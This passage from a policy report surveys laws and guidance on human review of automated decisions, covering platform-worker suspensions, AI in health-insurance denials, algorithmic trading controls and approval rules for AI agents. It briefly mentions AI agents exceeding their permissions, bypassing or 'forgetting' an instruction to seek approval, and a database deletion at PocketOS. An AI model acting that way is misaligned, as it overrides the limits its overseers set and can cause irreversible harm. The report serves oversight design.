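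This standard applies when someone asks for a review after an adverse outcome, and the company must provide one only "to the extent commercially reasonable". That limit could weaken the right considerably. An employer with 100,000 rejections might argue that it cannot afford to reopen them, but the cost depends on how many people ask, and a company that saved thousands of hours through automation would look unreasonable if it refused to spend fifty hours on appeals. The attorney general must adopt rules on this right by 1 January 2027, so counsel should look there first. In *Making review rights usable*, Contestability's comment on the draft rules, the graduate student Kerry Thornhill asks for records of what reviewers considered.

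The credit agent is easier to classify in Colorado than in California because the Act expressly treats a decision that materially reduces someone's access to a service as an adverse outcome. A lender can meet the Act's notice duties with the notices it already sends under federal credit law if they contain the required information, but it must still offer the review. If the lender wants one design for both states, the simplest choice is to let the agent decide and offer an appeal that meets both states' standards. Having an analyst decide each case would exempt the lender from California's notice requirements but not from Colorado's.

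Only the attorney general enforces the Act. It gives individuals no new right to sue, according to the Colorado General Assembly's official summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*. Until 2030, companies generally get 60 days to correct a violation unless it was deliberate or repeated, as 葉 explains.

### Whether federal action could remove these rules

Federal action could change these rules later, but that is not a good reason to miss the January date. The Trump administration has opposed state AI laws since December 2025, and its July 2026 proposal singled out Colorado's 2024 law, which the state had already repealed (Sequeira, 2026, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*). EPIC argues that no president or agency can erase state AI laws (Broadband Breakfast, late November 2026, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*). That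 is slightly too strong. An executive order cannot override state law by itself, but an agency can where Congress has given it the power. Congress could also pass a law that overrides state rules. *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (GovTech, 2026) describes a June draft, but that draft concerned state laws on AI *development*, and the California and Colorado rules mostly govern how businesses use the technology. Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January, and Smith and colleagues (2026, *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*) expect the differences between states to continue, though they think a federal standard is possible. A company should therefore build its notices and appeals for 1 January 2027 and have counsel watch both Congress and the xAI case.

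## Laws that reserve a decision to a person: platform work and health insurance

Some laws require a person to make a particular decision, and a company cannot comply by offering an appeal or writing a careful policy instead. In the EU, only a person may suspend or dismiss someone who works through an app. In California and several other US states, only a qualified health professional may deny coverage on the grounds that treatment is medically unnecessary. These rules apply to decisions that go against someone, and they allow software to do much of the remaining work.

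### Suspending a platform worker

The European Union's Platform Work Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2831 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), covers companies that organise paid work by individuals at a customer's request, at least partly online, and use automated systems to monitor the workers or make decisions about them. Ride-hailing and food delivery apps are typical cases. The example company would be covered if it ran an app that let customers order deliveries from freelance couriers.

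Under Article 10(5), any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account or contract "shall be taken by a human being". The same goes for any other decision "of equivalent detriment". The rule protects self-employed people as well as employees. It is stricter than Article 22 of the GDPR because it has no exceptions for consent or for decisions necessary for a contract.

There is also no exception for emergencies. If a passenger reports at three in the morning that her driver is drunk, the platform needs someone on duty who can suspend him. An automatic block "pending review" does not avoid this requirement, because it is itself a suspension.

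The company's agent could still collect a courier's delivery records, compare them with customers' complaints and recommend a suspension. The surest way to prevent it from carrying out the suspension is to deny it permission to change an account's status, so that suspending a courier requires an employee's login.

Article 10(5) covers "any decision" about a worker's account, and a manager who writes a rule that accounts close when the driver's licence expires has decided nothing about a particular driver. A platform might argue that the manager made the decision by writing the rule, and a court might have some sympathy, since an expired licence leaves little to decide. But the directive has no counterpart to the UK regulator's allowance for simple rules. Having an employee confirm each closure would cost the platform very little.

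The directive does not describe what the person must do before she decides, but a click alone is probably not enough. A literal reading would count fifty clicks on "suspend" in a minute as fifty decisions, which would make the rule almost worthless. Other provisions also count against that reading, because the staff who oversee automated decisions must have the competence, training and authority to override them, and the platform may not dismiss or discipline them for doing so. Data protection law also supports requiring more than a click, since the Amsterdam court in the Uber case refused to count a largely symbolic review. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) reports that Dutch regulators fined Uber €825 million in August 2026 for firing drivers through automated systems.

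Simet and Bacciarelli also cite a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas. Nearly a third said that an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of those were later cleared of wrongdoing. The figures are self-reported and come from outside the EU, so they do not give an error rate for European platforms. But they suggest that wrongful deactivation is common enough to justify reviewing a case before deactivating a worker.

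### Where a restriction begins

Article 10(5) does not mention the decisions an app makes most often, such as who gets the next job and how much it pays. Software can generally make these decisions alone, although they determine a courier's income.

It is unclear whether a person must make the decision when a low ranking has the same effect as a suspension. In 2020 a court in Bologna ruled that Deliveroo's system unlawfully penalised riders by cutting their access to shifts if they had missed work, even because of illness or a strike. Under the directive, a rider in that position could argue that the platform had restricted her account or done something equally detrimental. Her argument would be strong if she received no offers for a fortnight, but weak if she only dropped from first to third in the queue for one evening. A platform could flag riders whose offers fall sharply and have a person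 decide whether the fall should continue.

Refusing to pay for completed work is another doubtful case. Articles 9 and 11, on transparency and review, mention it, but Article 10(5) does not. The platform could argue that the legislators left it out on purpose. The courier could reply that losing a week's pay hurts more than a one-day suspension, and so is "of equivalent detriment". Unless national law settles the point, a person should decide whether to refuse payment.

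### Evaluation, reasons and review

The directive requires oversight of the whole system as well as this individual approval. At least every two years, the platform must evaluate how decisions that its automated systems took or supported have affected workers, with workers' representatives involved. The evaluation covers job allocation and pay, even though nobody approves each assignment. If it finds a high risk of discrimination or a breach of workers' rights, the platform must take the steps necessary to avoid such decisions in future, which may include changing the system or abandoning it.

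Article 11 also gives workers the right to an explanation of any decision that an automated system made or supported, and to discuss it with a contact person who has the necessary training and authority. If the platform suspends a worker or refuses to pay them, it must give written reasons no later than the day the decision takes effect. If the worker asks for a review, the platform must reply in writing within two weeks.

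The platform must correct a decision that infringed a worker's rights within two weeks of making the decision, so if a courier complains on the tenth day, the platform has only four days left to correct it. If correction is impossible, the platform must offer adequate compensation.

Article 11 does not apply to workers who are also "business users" under a 2019 EU regulation on online platforms, which has its own rules on reasons and complaints. A self-employed driver who offers rides to consumers may be a business user. Article 10(5) has no such exclusion, so a person must still decide whether to suspend the driver.

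Data protection authorities enforce these articles as far as they concern data protection, and they can impose fines up to the GDPR's upper limit.

### Which countries have adopted the directive

Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the 2 December 2026 deadline for putting the directive into national law (Haász, *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*, 2026). Lithuania's changes apply from January (15min, *Nuo sausio*). Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia have met parts of the directive, and Malta and Cyprus already had laws on platform workers' employment status. Simet and Bacciarelli counted eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, that had not published a draft law by 1 December. France was drafting its law but had said it would be late. On the day of the deadline, the European Commission urged states to adopt the rules "swiftly,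 fully and effectively" (The Brussels Times, *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive*, 2026).

A directive binds member states, so a worker generally cannot enforce it against a private company until national law contains the rule. A courier in Berlin cannot yet rely on Article 10(5) alone, although German courts must read existing law in line with the directive as far as they can. Article 22 of the GDPR protects her in the meantime. A platform that works across the EU would save little by building a separate suspension process for countries that are late in adopting the rule. Counsel should read each national law as it is passed, since states may protect workers more strongly than the directive does.

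### Who may refuse treatment in California

American health insurers often decide whether treatment is medically necessary before they agree to pay for it. This is called utilisation review, and a request for approval before treatment is called prior authorisation. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1120* (2024), in force since January 2025, regulates the software that insurers use for utilisation review.

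Under SB 1120, an AI system, algorithm or other software tool may not "deny, delay, or modify" health care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may determine medical necessity. The reviewer must consider the treating doctor's recommendation, the patient's clinical history where applicable, and the patient's individual circumstances. The Platform Work Directive, by contrast, does not specify what the person has to consider.

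Summaries often make the law sound weaker than it is. The Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Briefing Book 2026* describes it as restricting AI as the "sole means" of denying, delaying or modifying care, but the prohibition does not contain the word "solely". An insurer that let software refuse treatment and then had a nurse glance at the result might think, from the summary, that it had complied, but it would break the law.

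Software can probably approve a request alone, though the law does not expressly allow it. The ban does not mention approvals, and a separate provision lets ordinary "health plan personnel" approve requests, so an approval does not need a physician. Another sentence reserves every "determination of medical necessity" to a licensed professional, and approving treatment as necessary is arguably such a determination. But that sentence refers back to the rule on who may deny or modify a request, which suggests that it covers only those decisions. An insurer that wants more certainty could adopt a policy that certain treatments need no review.

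The ban on delay creates a practical problem for a system that waits for a person. Once a California insurer has the information it reasonably needs, it has at most five business days to decide an ordinary request before or during treatment, or 72 hours if the patient faces a serious and imminent threat. An agent that sends all doubtful cases to a doctor does not comply if the doctor takes nine days to reach them.

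The insurer must also give the treating doctor the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible for a refusal. That professional may have to explain the decision to the doctor, who knows the patient, and so has a reason to read the file. A wilful violation by a health plan is a crime.

### How other states word the rule

More than a dozen states now have rules on AI in coverage decisions, according to RISE's *AI health insurance laws* (2026). Seven passed laws in 2026: Alabama, Colorado, Georgia, Illinois, Iowa, Utah and Washington. RISE finds that all seven share the principle that an algorithm does not make the final decision on a denial. Their wording, however, varies enough to change what an insurer may build.

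The table cites the California and Alabama statutes directly, along with the Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1139* (2026). Its information on the 2025 laws of Arizona, Nebraska and Texas comes from an American Medical Association issue brief, and its information on Washington comes from the National Law Review and PYMNTS's *States Expand Guardrails on AI Use in Health Insurance Decisions*.

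| State | Acts covered | What the law requires |
|---|---|---|
| California | Denial, delay, modification | A professional determines medical necessity from the patient's own circumstances |
| Texas | Adverse determinations | An automated system may not make one "wholly or partly" |
| Alabama | Denial, delay or modification of a prior authorisation request | A professional always makes the determination |
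| Arizona | Denial | The medical director reviews each case and uses independent medical judgement |
| Nebraska | Denial, delay, modification | AI may not be the sole basis |
| Washington | Denial of prior authorisation | Only a licensed professional may deny, and AI may not be the sole basis |
| Colorado | Denial | A professional reviews and approves the denial, which may not rest solely on AI output |

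A "sole basis" rule is the easiest to satisfy on paper. If a doctor looks at a recommendation for two seconds and agrees, the insurer can say that the denial rested on both the software and her opinion. Arizona's demand for independent judgement makes that defence much harder. The Texas wording may go furthest, because if the doctor relies on the software's recommendation, the software has arguably made the denial "partly". By contrast, an Oklahoma bill would require qualified people to review each determination but not to exercise independent judgement, according to an article on Mondaq.

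Colorado's law, which applies from 1 January 2027, is the most explicit about favourable decisions, allowing AI to assist with utilisation review, "including expedited approvals". Washington's law lets AI approve requests but not deny them without a professional's review, according to DistilINFO. So an insurer in either state could have software approve clear cases within seconds and send the rest to clinicians.

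Colorado's insurers must also tell the state at which points they use AI, what qualifications the reviewers have and whether a person must approve a refusal. An insurer should make sure its software works as described, since a regulator can compare it with the filing.

### What a signature can conceal

Laws in many states already required a company doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejected it on medical grounds. ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, showed that this review could be little more than a signature at Cigna, one of the largest American insurers. Cigna's PXDX system compared each test or procedure with a list of diagnoses for which the company considered it acceptable. If the patient's diagnosis was not on the list, the system marked the claim for denial and a doctor signed the denial.

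According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor denied 121,000 in the first two months of that year. Former employees said doctors signed in batches without opening the patients' files, and one described clearing fifty claims in ten seconds.

Cigna had a physician's name on every refusal, but at 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 claims take only 100 hours. Spending three minutes on each would take 15,000 hours, or about 45 doctors working full-time for the two months.

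Cigna sent one of those refusals to Nick van Terheyden, a physician whose own doctor had ordered a $350 blood test for a suspected vitamin D deficiency. The test confirmed the deficiency, but Cigna called the test medically unnecessary. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because the records showed no earlier deficiency. An independent reviewer overturned it seven months after the test.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had created the system to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, and that claims with correct diagnosis codes were approved automatically. It called the description of doctors refusing claims without examining them "incorrect", but declined to give details. It also said that the reviews happened after treatment and so did not deny anyone care. That is fair for the care already given, but a patient who receives an unexpected bill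 may avoid the next test.

Patients also sued Cigna in federal court in California in July 2023, in *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*, and in March 2025 the judge allowed part of the case to continue. A similar suit, filed in November 2023, alleges that UnitedHealthcare used AI to deny claims. In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed much of that suit but let the contract claims proceed, because the insurance documents had said that clinical staff and physicians would make these decisions. Neither ruling settled whether the insurer had done anything wrong, and counsel should check both cases for later decisions. The Minnesota ruling also matters to companies outside health insurance, because a customer contract that promises a human decision can create a duty that no statute imposes.

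Not all of the new state laws would apply to a system like PXDX. California's would, because it covers any "software tool" and includes reviews done after treatment. A doctor who never opens the file cannot have considered the patient's history, as the law requires. Alabama's rule on who must decide applies to requests for prior authorisation, but PXDX dealt with bills for completed treatment. Colorado's law covers only "artificial intelligence systems", and a fixed list of matching codes may not qualify as one. That definition comes from the part of the state code that contained the 2024 AI Act, so counsel should check the current text.

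### Why refusals and approvals get different treatment

These laws require a person to decide where a mistake would harm someone who had no part in choosing the system. For example, software that wrongly refuses a blood test harms the patient. If it wrongly approves the test, the insurer loses $350, and it can limit such losses by allowing automatic approval only for cheap treatments.

Appeals are a poor remedy for this because few people appeal. Cigna expected only 5% of patients to contest a PXDX denial. InsuranceNewsNet's *New California law prohibits using AI as basis to deny health insurance* reports that state senator Josh Becker, who wrote SB 1120, cited data showing that American insurers denied more than 49 million claims in 2021 and that customers appealed fewer than 0.2% of them. A right to human review on request, like the one in Colorado's general law on automated decisions,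 would have left nearly all of those denials unexamined.

Reserving refusals to a person also changes which claims are profitable to refuse. Former insurance executives told ProPublica that an ordinary denial could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so it was cheaper for Cigna to pay small claims. PXDX made refusing them cheap. When Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the list, it estimated that this would lead it to refuse 17,800 more claims a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per claim. A real review could easily cost more than that. Alan Muney, the doctor whose team built the system, objects that manual review adds to medicine's administrative costs and that everyone gains when insurers refuse unneeded care. His objection has some weight for useless tests, but the insurer could openly remove those from its coverage instead of having doctors sign refusals they have not considered.

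Whether a law requires a person to make a decision does not always depend on whether the decision is adverse. An app may lower a courier's pay without a person's approval. The EU AI Act requires two people to confirm a biometric match even if the purpose is to find a missing child. Colorado's health insurance law also forbids insurers to cover psychotherapy that an AI system conducts directly, which reserves the treatment itself to a person and not just decisions about it.

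Some decisions that favour one person are also adverse to another. Reinstating a driver whom a passenger has accused of assault favours the driver, and the Platform Work Directive allows software to do it, though the platform would be unwise to let it. Paying a fraudulent invoice favours the supplier at the example company's expense, and none of these laws requires a person to approve the payment.

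## Algorithmic trading: control by limits set in advance

Firms that trade by computer send orders to stock exchanges far faster than anyone could approve them. Both EU and US law allow this, but a firm must set limits that automatically block faulty orders and review its controls every year. The EU rules also require testing, live monitoring and a way to cancel all outstanding orders at once. People still make decisions, mostly about whether to put the system into use, how high to set the limits and what to do when something goes wrong.

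### The EU rules, from testing to yearly review

Article 17 of MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment firms, governs algorithmic trading, in which a computer decides matters such as the timing, price or quantity of an order with little or no human intervention. The current wording, reproduced in Better Regulation's *Article 17 Algorithmic trading*, requires a firm to have "effective systems and risk controls" that keep its trading within suitable limits and prevent erroneous orders. The PRA Rulebook's *Algorithmic Trading* applies almost the same words to firms that the UK's Prudential Regulation Authority supervises.

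The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU)* (2016), a technical standard that lawyers cite as Delegated Regulation 2017/589, sets out the details. Suppose a firm writes an algorithm that buys shares for a pension fund in small lots. The firm first has to test it in an environment separate from its live systems, to make sure it does not behave in unintended ways or contribute to disorderly trading. A person designated by senior management must then authorise its deployment and any later substantial update. The firm also sets limits on how many kinds of share the algorithm may trade, the price, value and number of its orders, the positions it may build up and the number of trading venues it may use.

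Once the algorithm is running, every order passes through automatic checks before it leaves the firm. A price collar blocks orders outside a set price range. Other checks block orders of unusually high value or volume and cap the number of messages the firm sends to the market. The firm also needs a throttle that switches the system off after the algorithm has repeated its strategy a set number of times. Only a designated member of staff can switch the system on again.

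Sometimes the firm will want to send an order that its own checks have blocked, perhaps because the pension fund really does want to make an unusually large purchase. The firm may do this only in exceptional circumstances and for that specific trade, and only if the risk management function verifies the order and a designated individual authorises it. The regulation therefore requires synchronous approval only for the few orders that the limits have stopped.

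While the firm is sending orders, the trader in charge of the algorithm or a risk control function must monitor its trading in real time. Staff in a separate risk control function may not report to the trader and must be able to challenge the trader's decisions. The monitoring systems must produce an alert within five seconds of a relevant event. The firm must also have a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders, though it cannot reverse completed trades. According to ESMA, the EU's securities markets authority, a single decision by the firm should be enough to trigger it. The kill functionality resembles the stop function in Article 14 of the AI Act.

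Every year the firm assesses its algorithms, controls and approval procedures. Its risk managers write a validation report, which senior management must approve. The firm also has to test whether its systems can cope with twice the highest trading volume of the previous six months.

The regulation's preamble exempts an algorithm from the testing requirements if it only proposes investments and a person carries out the resulting orders by non-automated means. The EU legislator therefore treated human involvement as a partial substitute for testing, and a firm that removes the person has to do more testing beforehand.

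### Who controls the limits under the US rule

In the United States, the main rule on automated market access is Rule 15c3-5, the Market Access Rule, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in November 2010. Brokers had been letting customers trade electronically under the brokers' own identifiers, and the SEC's *Risk management controls for brokers or dealers with market access* (2010) expresses concern that some brokers were not controlling the risks.

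Under the SEC's *Market Access Rule 15c3-5*, a broker's controls must be reasonably designed to reject orders that would exceed a credit or capital threshold set in advance, both for each customer and for the broker as a whole. They must also reject orders of the wrong price or size and orders that look like duplicates. FINRA, the industry's own regulator for US brokers, explains in *Market Access* that these checks must happen before the trade, which effectively bans "naked" access, where a customer's orders reach the exchange unfiltered. The broker must review the controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply.

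The controls must be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control". A hedge fund that trades through a broker cannot set the limits on its own orders, because it may want to raise them just when they matter. A broker may delegate some regulatory checks, but not the financial limits, to another registered broker that is closer to the ultimate customer, and it remains responsible for all the controls. FINRA's *Market Access Rule* describes firms that fell short by letting a trading venue set their financial thresholds without the firms' involvement.

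A company that lets AI agents spend money could use this idea even though the rule does not apply to it. The company should control the spending limit itself rather than leave it to the agent's vendor, and the agent should not be able to change it. If the limit is written only in the agent's instructions, the company depends on the agent to follow it.

### How Knight Capital lost $460 million

On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, which handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares, lost more than $460 million through a software error that lasted about 45 minutes. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes the events in detail. Knight settled without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

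Knight used an automated router to split each customer's order into smaller orders and send those to the exchanges. The router still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg originally counted the shares it bought or sold and stopped when the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counting to a different place in the program without testing whether Power Peg still worked.

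In late July 2012 Knight installed new code on the router so that its customers could take part in a New York Stock Exchange programme. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting, that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician forgot to copy the code to one of the router's eight servers. Knight had no procedure requiring a second technician to check the work, and nobody noticed the mistake.

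When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers handled the orders correctly. The flag switched on Power Peg on the eighth server, and it kept sending orders long after it had filled the customers' orders. The router turned 212 customer orders into millions of small ones, which led to about 4 million trades. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and had sold about $3.15 billion of other shares it did not own.

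From about 8:01 that morning, almost an hour and a half before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". These emails could have warned staff of the problem, but Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived.

### Why watching was not enough

Senior staff at Knight saw when the market opened that a large position was building up in one of the firm's accounts. But their monitoring tool raised no alarms and did not show the account's limit, so anyone looking at it had to know the limit already. The tool also lagged when trading was heavy. The account held positions from several sources, which made it hard to tell where the new ones came from.

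Knight also had no procedure for such an incident and no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. Its technicians looked for the cause while the router kept trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which activated Power Peg on those servers too.

Speed made each of these weaknesses worse. Knight made four million trades in 45 minutes, or almost 1,500 a second, and lost about $10 million a minute. If someone had shut the system down after five minutes, which would have been quick for a problem nobody yet understood, Knight might still have lost some $50 million. Even the EU's five-second alert would have arrived after several thousand trades.

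A person could not realistically have approved each order. At three seconds each, 4 million approvals would take one person more than a year and a half of full-time work. The approver would probably have seen nothing wrong either, because the average trade was for only about 100 shares and the fault was in the repetition, which someone looking at one order at a time would not see.

For the same reason, a cap on the size of each order would not have helped. The SEC's findings point to other controls that probably would have:

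- **A second look at the installation.** The SEC calls this a "simple double-check" that could have revealed the missed server, several days before any harm.
- **A comparison of orders in and orders out.** A router that receives 212 orders and sends out millions is plainly malfunctioning, and a program could detect this very quickly.
- **An automatic stop linked to a capital limit.** The account where the positions built up had a limit of $2 million, but nothing stopped trading when it went over. If the positions grew at a steady pace, they passed that limit in about a second.

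The example also counts against relying too readily on limits. Knight was already subject to the Market Access Rule and had assessed its own controls as adequate. Many of those controls worked, but they checked orders before the orders reached the router, where the error arose. In its reviews, Knight mostly listed its controls and confirmed that they functioned, without considering what would happen if the router failed. Ten months before the router error, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its trading desks accidentally used test data in the live market, and it had responded with fixes for that particular problem.

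Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule. The SEC faulted Knight for lacking a second technician at the installation and staff with clear instructions for an emergency. It did not fault Knight for letting the router trade without human approval.

### What financial regulators say about AI agents

Since 2025, financial regulators have begun to address AI agents directly, and so far they have mostly asked for supervision and limits. FINRA's 2026 oversight report, published in December 2025, made agents a new focus, according to Debevoise's *FINRA's 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). The report's chapter on AI, *GenAI*, lists agents that act "without human validation and approval" among the risks. It invites firms to consider where to have a human in the loop and how to monitor an agent's access, track its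 actions and restrict its behaviour, but it does not demand approval.

FINRA's Greg Ruppert followed this with a post, *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, published on 27 January 2026 according to Orrick's *FINRA publishes agentic AI overview within financial services* (2026). Ruppert describes the kinds of agent that firms are beginning to explore, including some that devise trading strategies and carry out trades "with varying levels of human oversight". The post creates no new requirements, and Ruppert does not say which level of oversight is enough. FINRA's existing rules, including the duty to have a reasonable system of supervision, apply whatever technology a firm uses.

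FINRA's 2027 report, published on 7 December 2026, goes further. It suggests these practices for AI agents: narrow access to systems, no access to systems for trading, payments or account changes, detailed activity logs, and clear authority to shut an agent down (Almazora, 2026, *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny*). A quarter of FINRA's member firms now report using generative AI, twice the share of a year earlier.

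The suggestion to keep agents out of trading systems is stricter than anything the Market Access Rule requires of an ordinary algorithm. One possible reason is that a trading algorithm has a single job, whereas an agent may act beyond its assigned task, a risk that FINRA mentions. Taken literally, the suggestion would rule out the trading agents in Ruppert's post. It makes more sense as a default, and a firm would need a good reason and strong controls to depart from it.

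On 24 November 2026, the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) set out its expectations for firms, technology providers and social media platforms in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026). According to Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026), the FCA reminded firms that they and their senior managers keep their obligations when the firm uses agents. O'Hanlon's *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* (2026) reports that the FCA wants agents to have clear limits that protect consumers. Counsel should also read the examples of good and poor practice in *AI in financial services* (2026), which the FCA updated on 1 December, in case they call for customer confirmation for particular products.

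The FCA has so far relied on general rules. Its chair, Ashley Alder, names two in International Adviser's *FCA publishes roadmap on how to prepare for next phase*: the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to aim for good outcomes for retail customers, and the Senior Managers Regime, which makes named executives answerable for their areas. This approach may change, because a review for the FCA by its executive director Sheldon Mills recommends adapting the regulatory framework as AI models become more autonomous.

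Using an AI agent to decide the price or timing of orders with little human intervention counts as algorithmic trading under MiFID II, the EU's existing trading rules. The firm must therefore test the agent, set limits on it and be able to cancel its orders, as with any other trading algorithm. ESMA's supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading focuses on governance, testing and outsourcing. Outsourcing matters for agents because many firms will buy the underlying model, and under the technical standard a firm stays fully responsible for software it buys.

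### How far the comparison with trading goes

A company might argue that if the law lets software trade billions of euros within preset limits, it should let an agent do ordinary office work within such limits too. The argument is good for the example company's invoice agent, because paying invoices, like trading, puts money at risk, and most of the trading controls have an obvious equivalent. The argument is harder to make for the recruitment agent. The figures below are invented.

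| Trading control | For the invoice agent | For the recruitment agent |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum order value | No payment above €10,000 without approval | No equivalent, since a rejection has no size |
| Price collar | The amount must match the purchase order to within 2% | No agreed correct answer to compare with |
| Check for duplicates | No second payment for the same invoice | Catches an application processed twice, but not a wrong rejection |
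| Capital threshold | No more than €200,000 a day in total | A cap of 100 rejections a day, right or wrong |
| Cancelling all orders | Holds every payment that has not left the bank | Holds every email that has not gone out |

A limit on rejections is still worth having. If an update makes the recruitment agent reject everyone with a foreign degree, a daily cap means the company wrongly rejects dozens of people rather than thousands before someone checks. But each of those people has lost a chance at a job, and the cap does not identify them.

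Trading limits can tolerate individual errors because they protect the firm and the market from accumulated losses, and a broker can recover losses from bad trades with good ones. But a correct rejection of one applicant does not make up for the wrongful rejection of another, and data protection law gives rights to each applicant individually. This is the main reason a limit that satisfies a trading regulator would not satisfy Article 22 of the GDPR.

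Mistakes in trading are also easier to discover. A firm that buys the wrong shares can see the position on its books within seconds and knows exactly what it cost. An employer that rejects the best applicant never sees her work, so its accounts don't show the error. Money can usually compensate for a trading loss, too, although Knight's orders also moved share prices and left some other investors with worse deals.

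The credit agent falls in between. Its decisions are amounts in euros, so the company can easily cap cuts at 20% each or 200 a day. The effect of a cut on a customer is harder to express as a number, because the same sum matters far more to some people than to others.

A good reply to these objections is that limits on an agent's spending and access restrict what it can do, so nobody has to measure the harm in advance. A narrower access token would have prevented the deletion at PocketOS, whatever the database was worth. Such limits also work when nobody can predict how an agent will behave, which matters because an agent built on a language model is harder to test exhaustively than a trading algorithm. A payment system can block a €50,000 transfer regardless of why the agent requested it. FINRA's suggestions on narrow access follow the same approach.

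The reply is convincing for harm that an agent causes by exceeding its permissions, but less convincing for harm it causes while acting within them. A recruitment agent needs permission to reject applicants to do its job, and it can reject the wrong ones without breaking any limit. The invoice agent has a milder form of this problem, because a fraudster who learns that payments below €10,000 go through automatically can send invoices for €9,500.

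A trader can manipulate a share price with orders that are each small enough to pass every check. The EU technical standard therefore also requires automated surveillance of all the firm's orders, with alerts by the next trading day. Staff follow up suspicious patterns and report them. The example company could monitor its invoices in the same way, checking each morning for new suppliers, changed bank details and a run of payments just below the limit.

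Knight's checks came before the component that failed. This also suggests that the company should check the invoice agent's payments at the last point before the money leaves, in the payment system or at the bank. The check should compare outgoing payments with what the company owes, and a person then has to decide whether to release the ones that fail.

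## AI agents: which actions a person should approve, and how well people review them

Official guidance on AI agents generally recommends that a person approve high-stakes, irreversible or unusual actions, and that preset limits govern the rest. The evidence on reviewers supports being selective, because people who face a long stream of requests miss most of the dangerous ones. A company may therefore prevent more harm by having a person review 500 actions than 10,000, but only if its rules pick out the 500 that most need review. In one experiment, the rules that users wrote for themselves did worse than asking them about each action.

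### Singapore's framework

In January 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) launched a framework for organisations that deploy AI agents. The government's announcement, MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), describes it as guidance and a "living document". The current version, IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), dates from May and reflects feedback from more than 60 companies. Compliance is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Bird & Bird's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. The framework is also useful outside Singapore because it explains in more detail than most laws when an agent should stop and ask a person.

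IMDA starts by distinguishing an agent's action-space (which systems it can reach, and whether it can change them or only read them) from its autonomy (how far it chooses its own steps). A company can restrict one without the other. For example, a programming agent diagnosing a fault might choose which files to search and in what order, but have no permission to change anything. If it also cannot send what it reads to anyone else, nobody needs to approve its steps, because the worst it can do is waste time or give a wrong diagnosis.

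IMDA prefers limits that software enforces, including approval steps, to limits that exist only in the agent's instructions. In a case study on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, it advises companies to build the approval step into the system where they can, because an agent may bypass or "forget" an instruction to ask first.

One of IMDA's examples comes close to pure policy-level control. Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong, uses an agent to run its monthly payroll. Before each run, the human resources director issues a digital credential that sets which employee records the agent may use, the caps on expense claims and a ceiling on the total bank transfer. Secure hardware checks every action against the credential and blocks anything outside it. The director makes one decision a month instead of one for each salary. The ceiling alone would not catch an error such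 as swapping two employees' expenses, so the company still needs a way to find errors within the limits.

### Which actions IMDA would send to a person

IMDA suggests four kinds of action that may need a person's approval:

- high-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data, making a final decision in healthcare or law, or doing anything that may create liability;
- irreversible actions, such as permanently deleting data, sending messages or making payments;
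- unusual behaviour, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median;
- actions that the user wants to approve, such as purchases above a certain amount.

It makes more sense to consider irreversibility together with the size of the possible harm. A €40 payment to a regular supplier is hard to recall, but a mistake costs little. Read literally, the second item would require a person to approve every invoice and email. IMDA probably does not intend this, because elsewhere it describes an agent needing approval only at critical steps, such as "making a payment above a predefined amount".

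When Dayos, a business software company, gave an agent its internal IT requests, it scored each type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review the work at each step. The agent handles about 60% of requests, including password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a selection of these every two weeks. For another 30%, such as failed connections between systems, the agent diagnoses the problem and proposes a repair, which an engineer must approve. The agent does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

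As the last group shows, a company can also keep a task away from the agent entirely. Checking a complicated security change properly may take an engineer as long as making it, so having her approve the agent's work would save little time and might encourage her to skip the check. The first group is more questionable because it includes requests for access to systems, which Dayos considers fully reversible. An administrator can withdraw access within a minute, but the company cannot get back files that someone copied in the meantime.

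IMDA also advises that approval requests be short and make the risk clear, without pages of logs. When the agent proposes a plan, letting the person edit it may be more productive than offering only "approve" and "reject". For a high-risk action, the company can require a written reason for approving or rejecting it. Tencent's programming agent, CodeBuddy, explains complex commands in plain language, including any side effects. It reads files without asking, but needs approval to change them.

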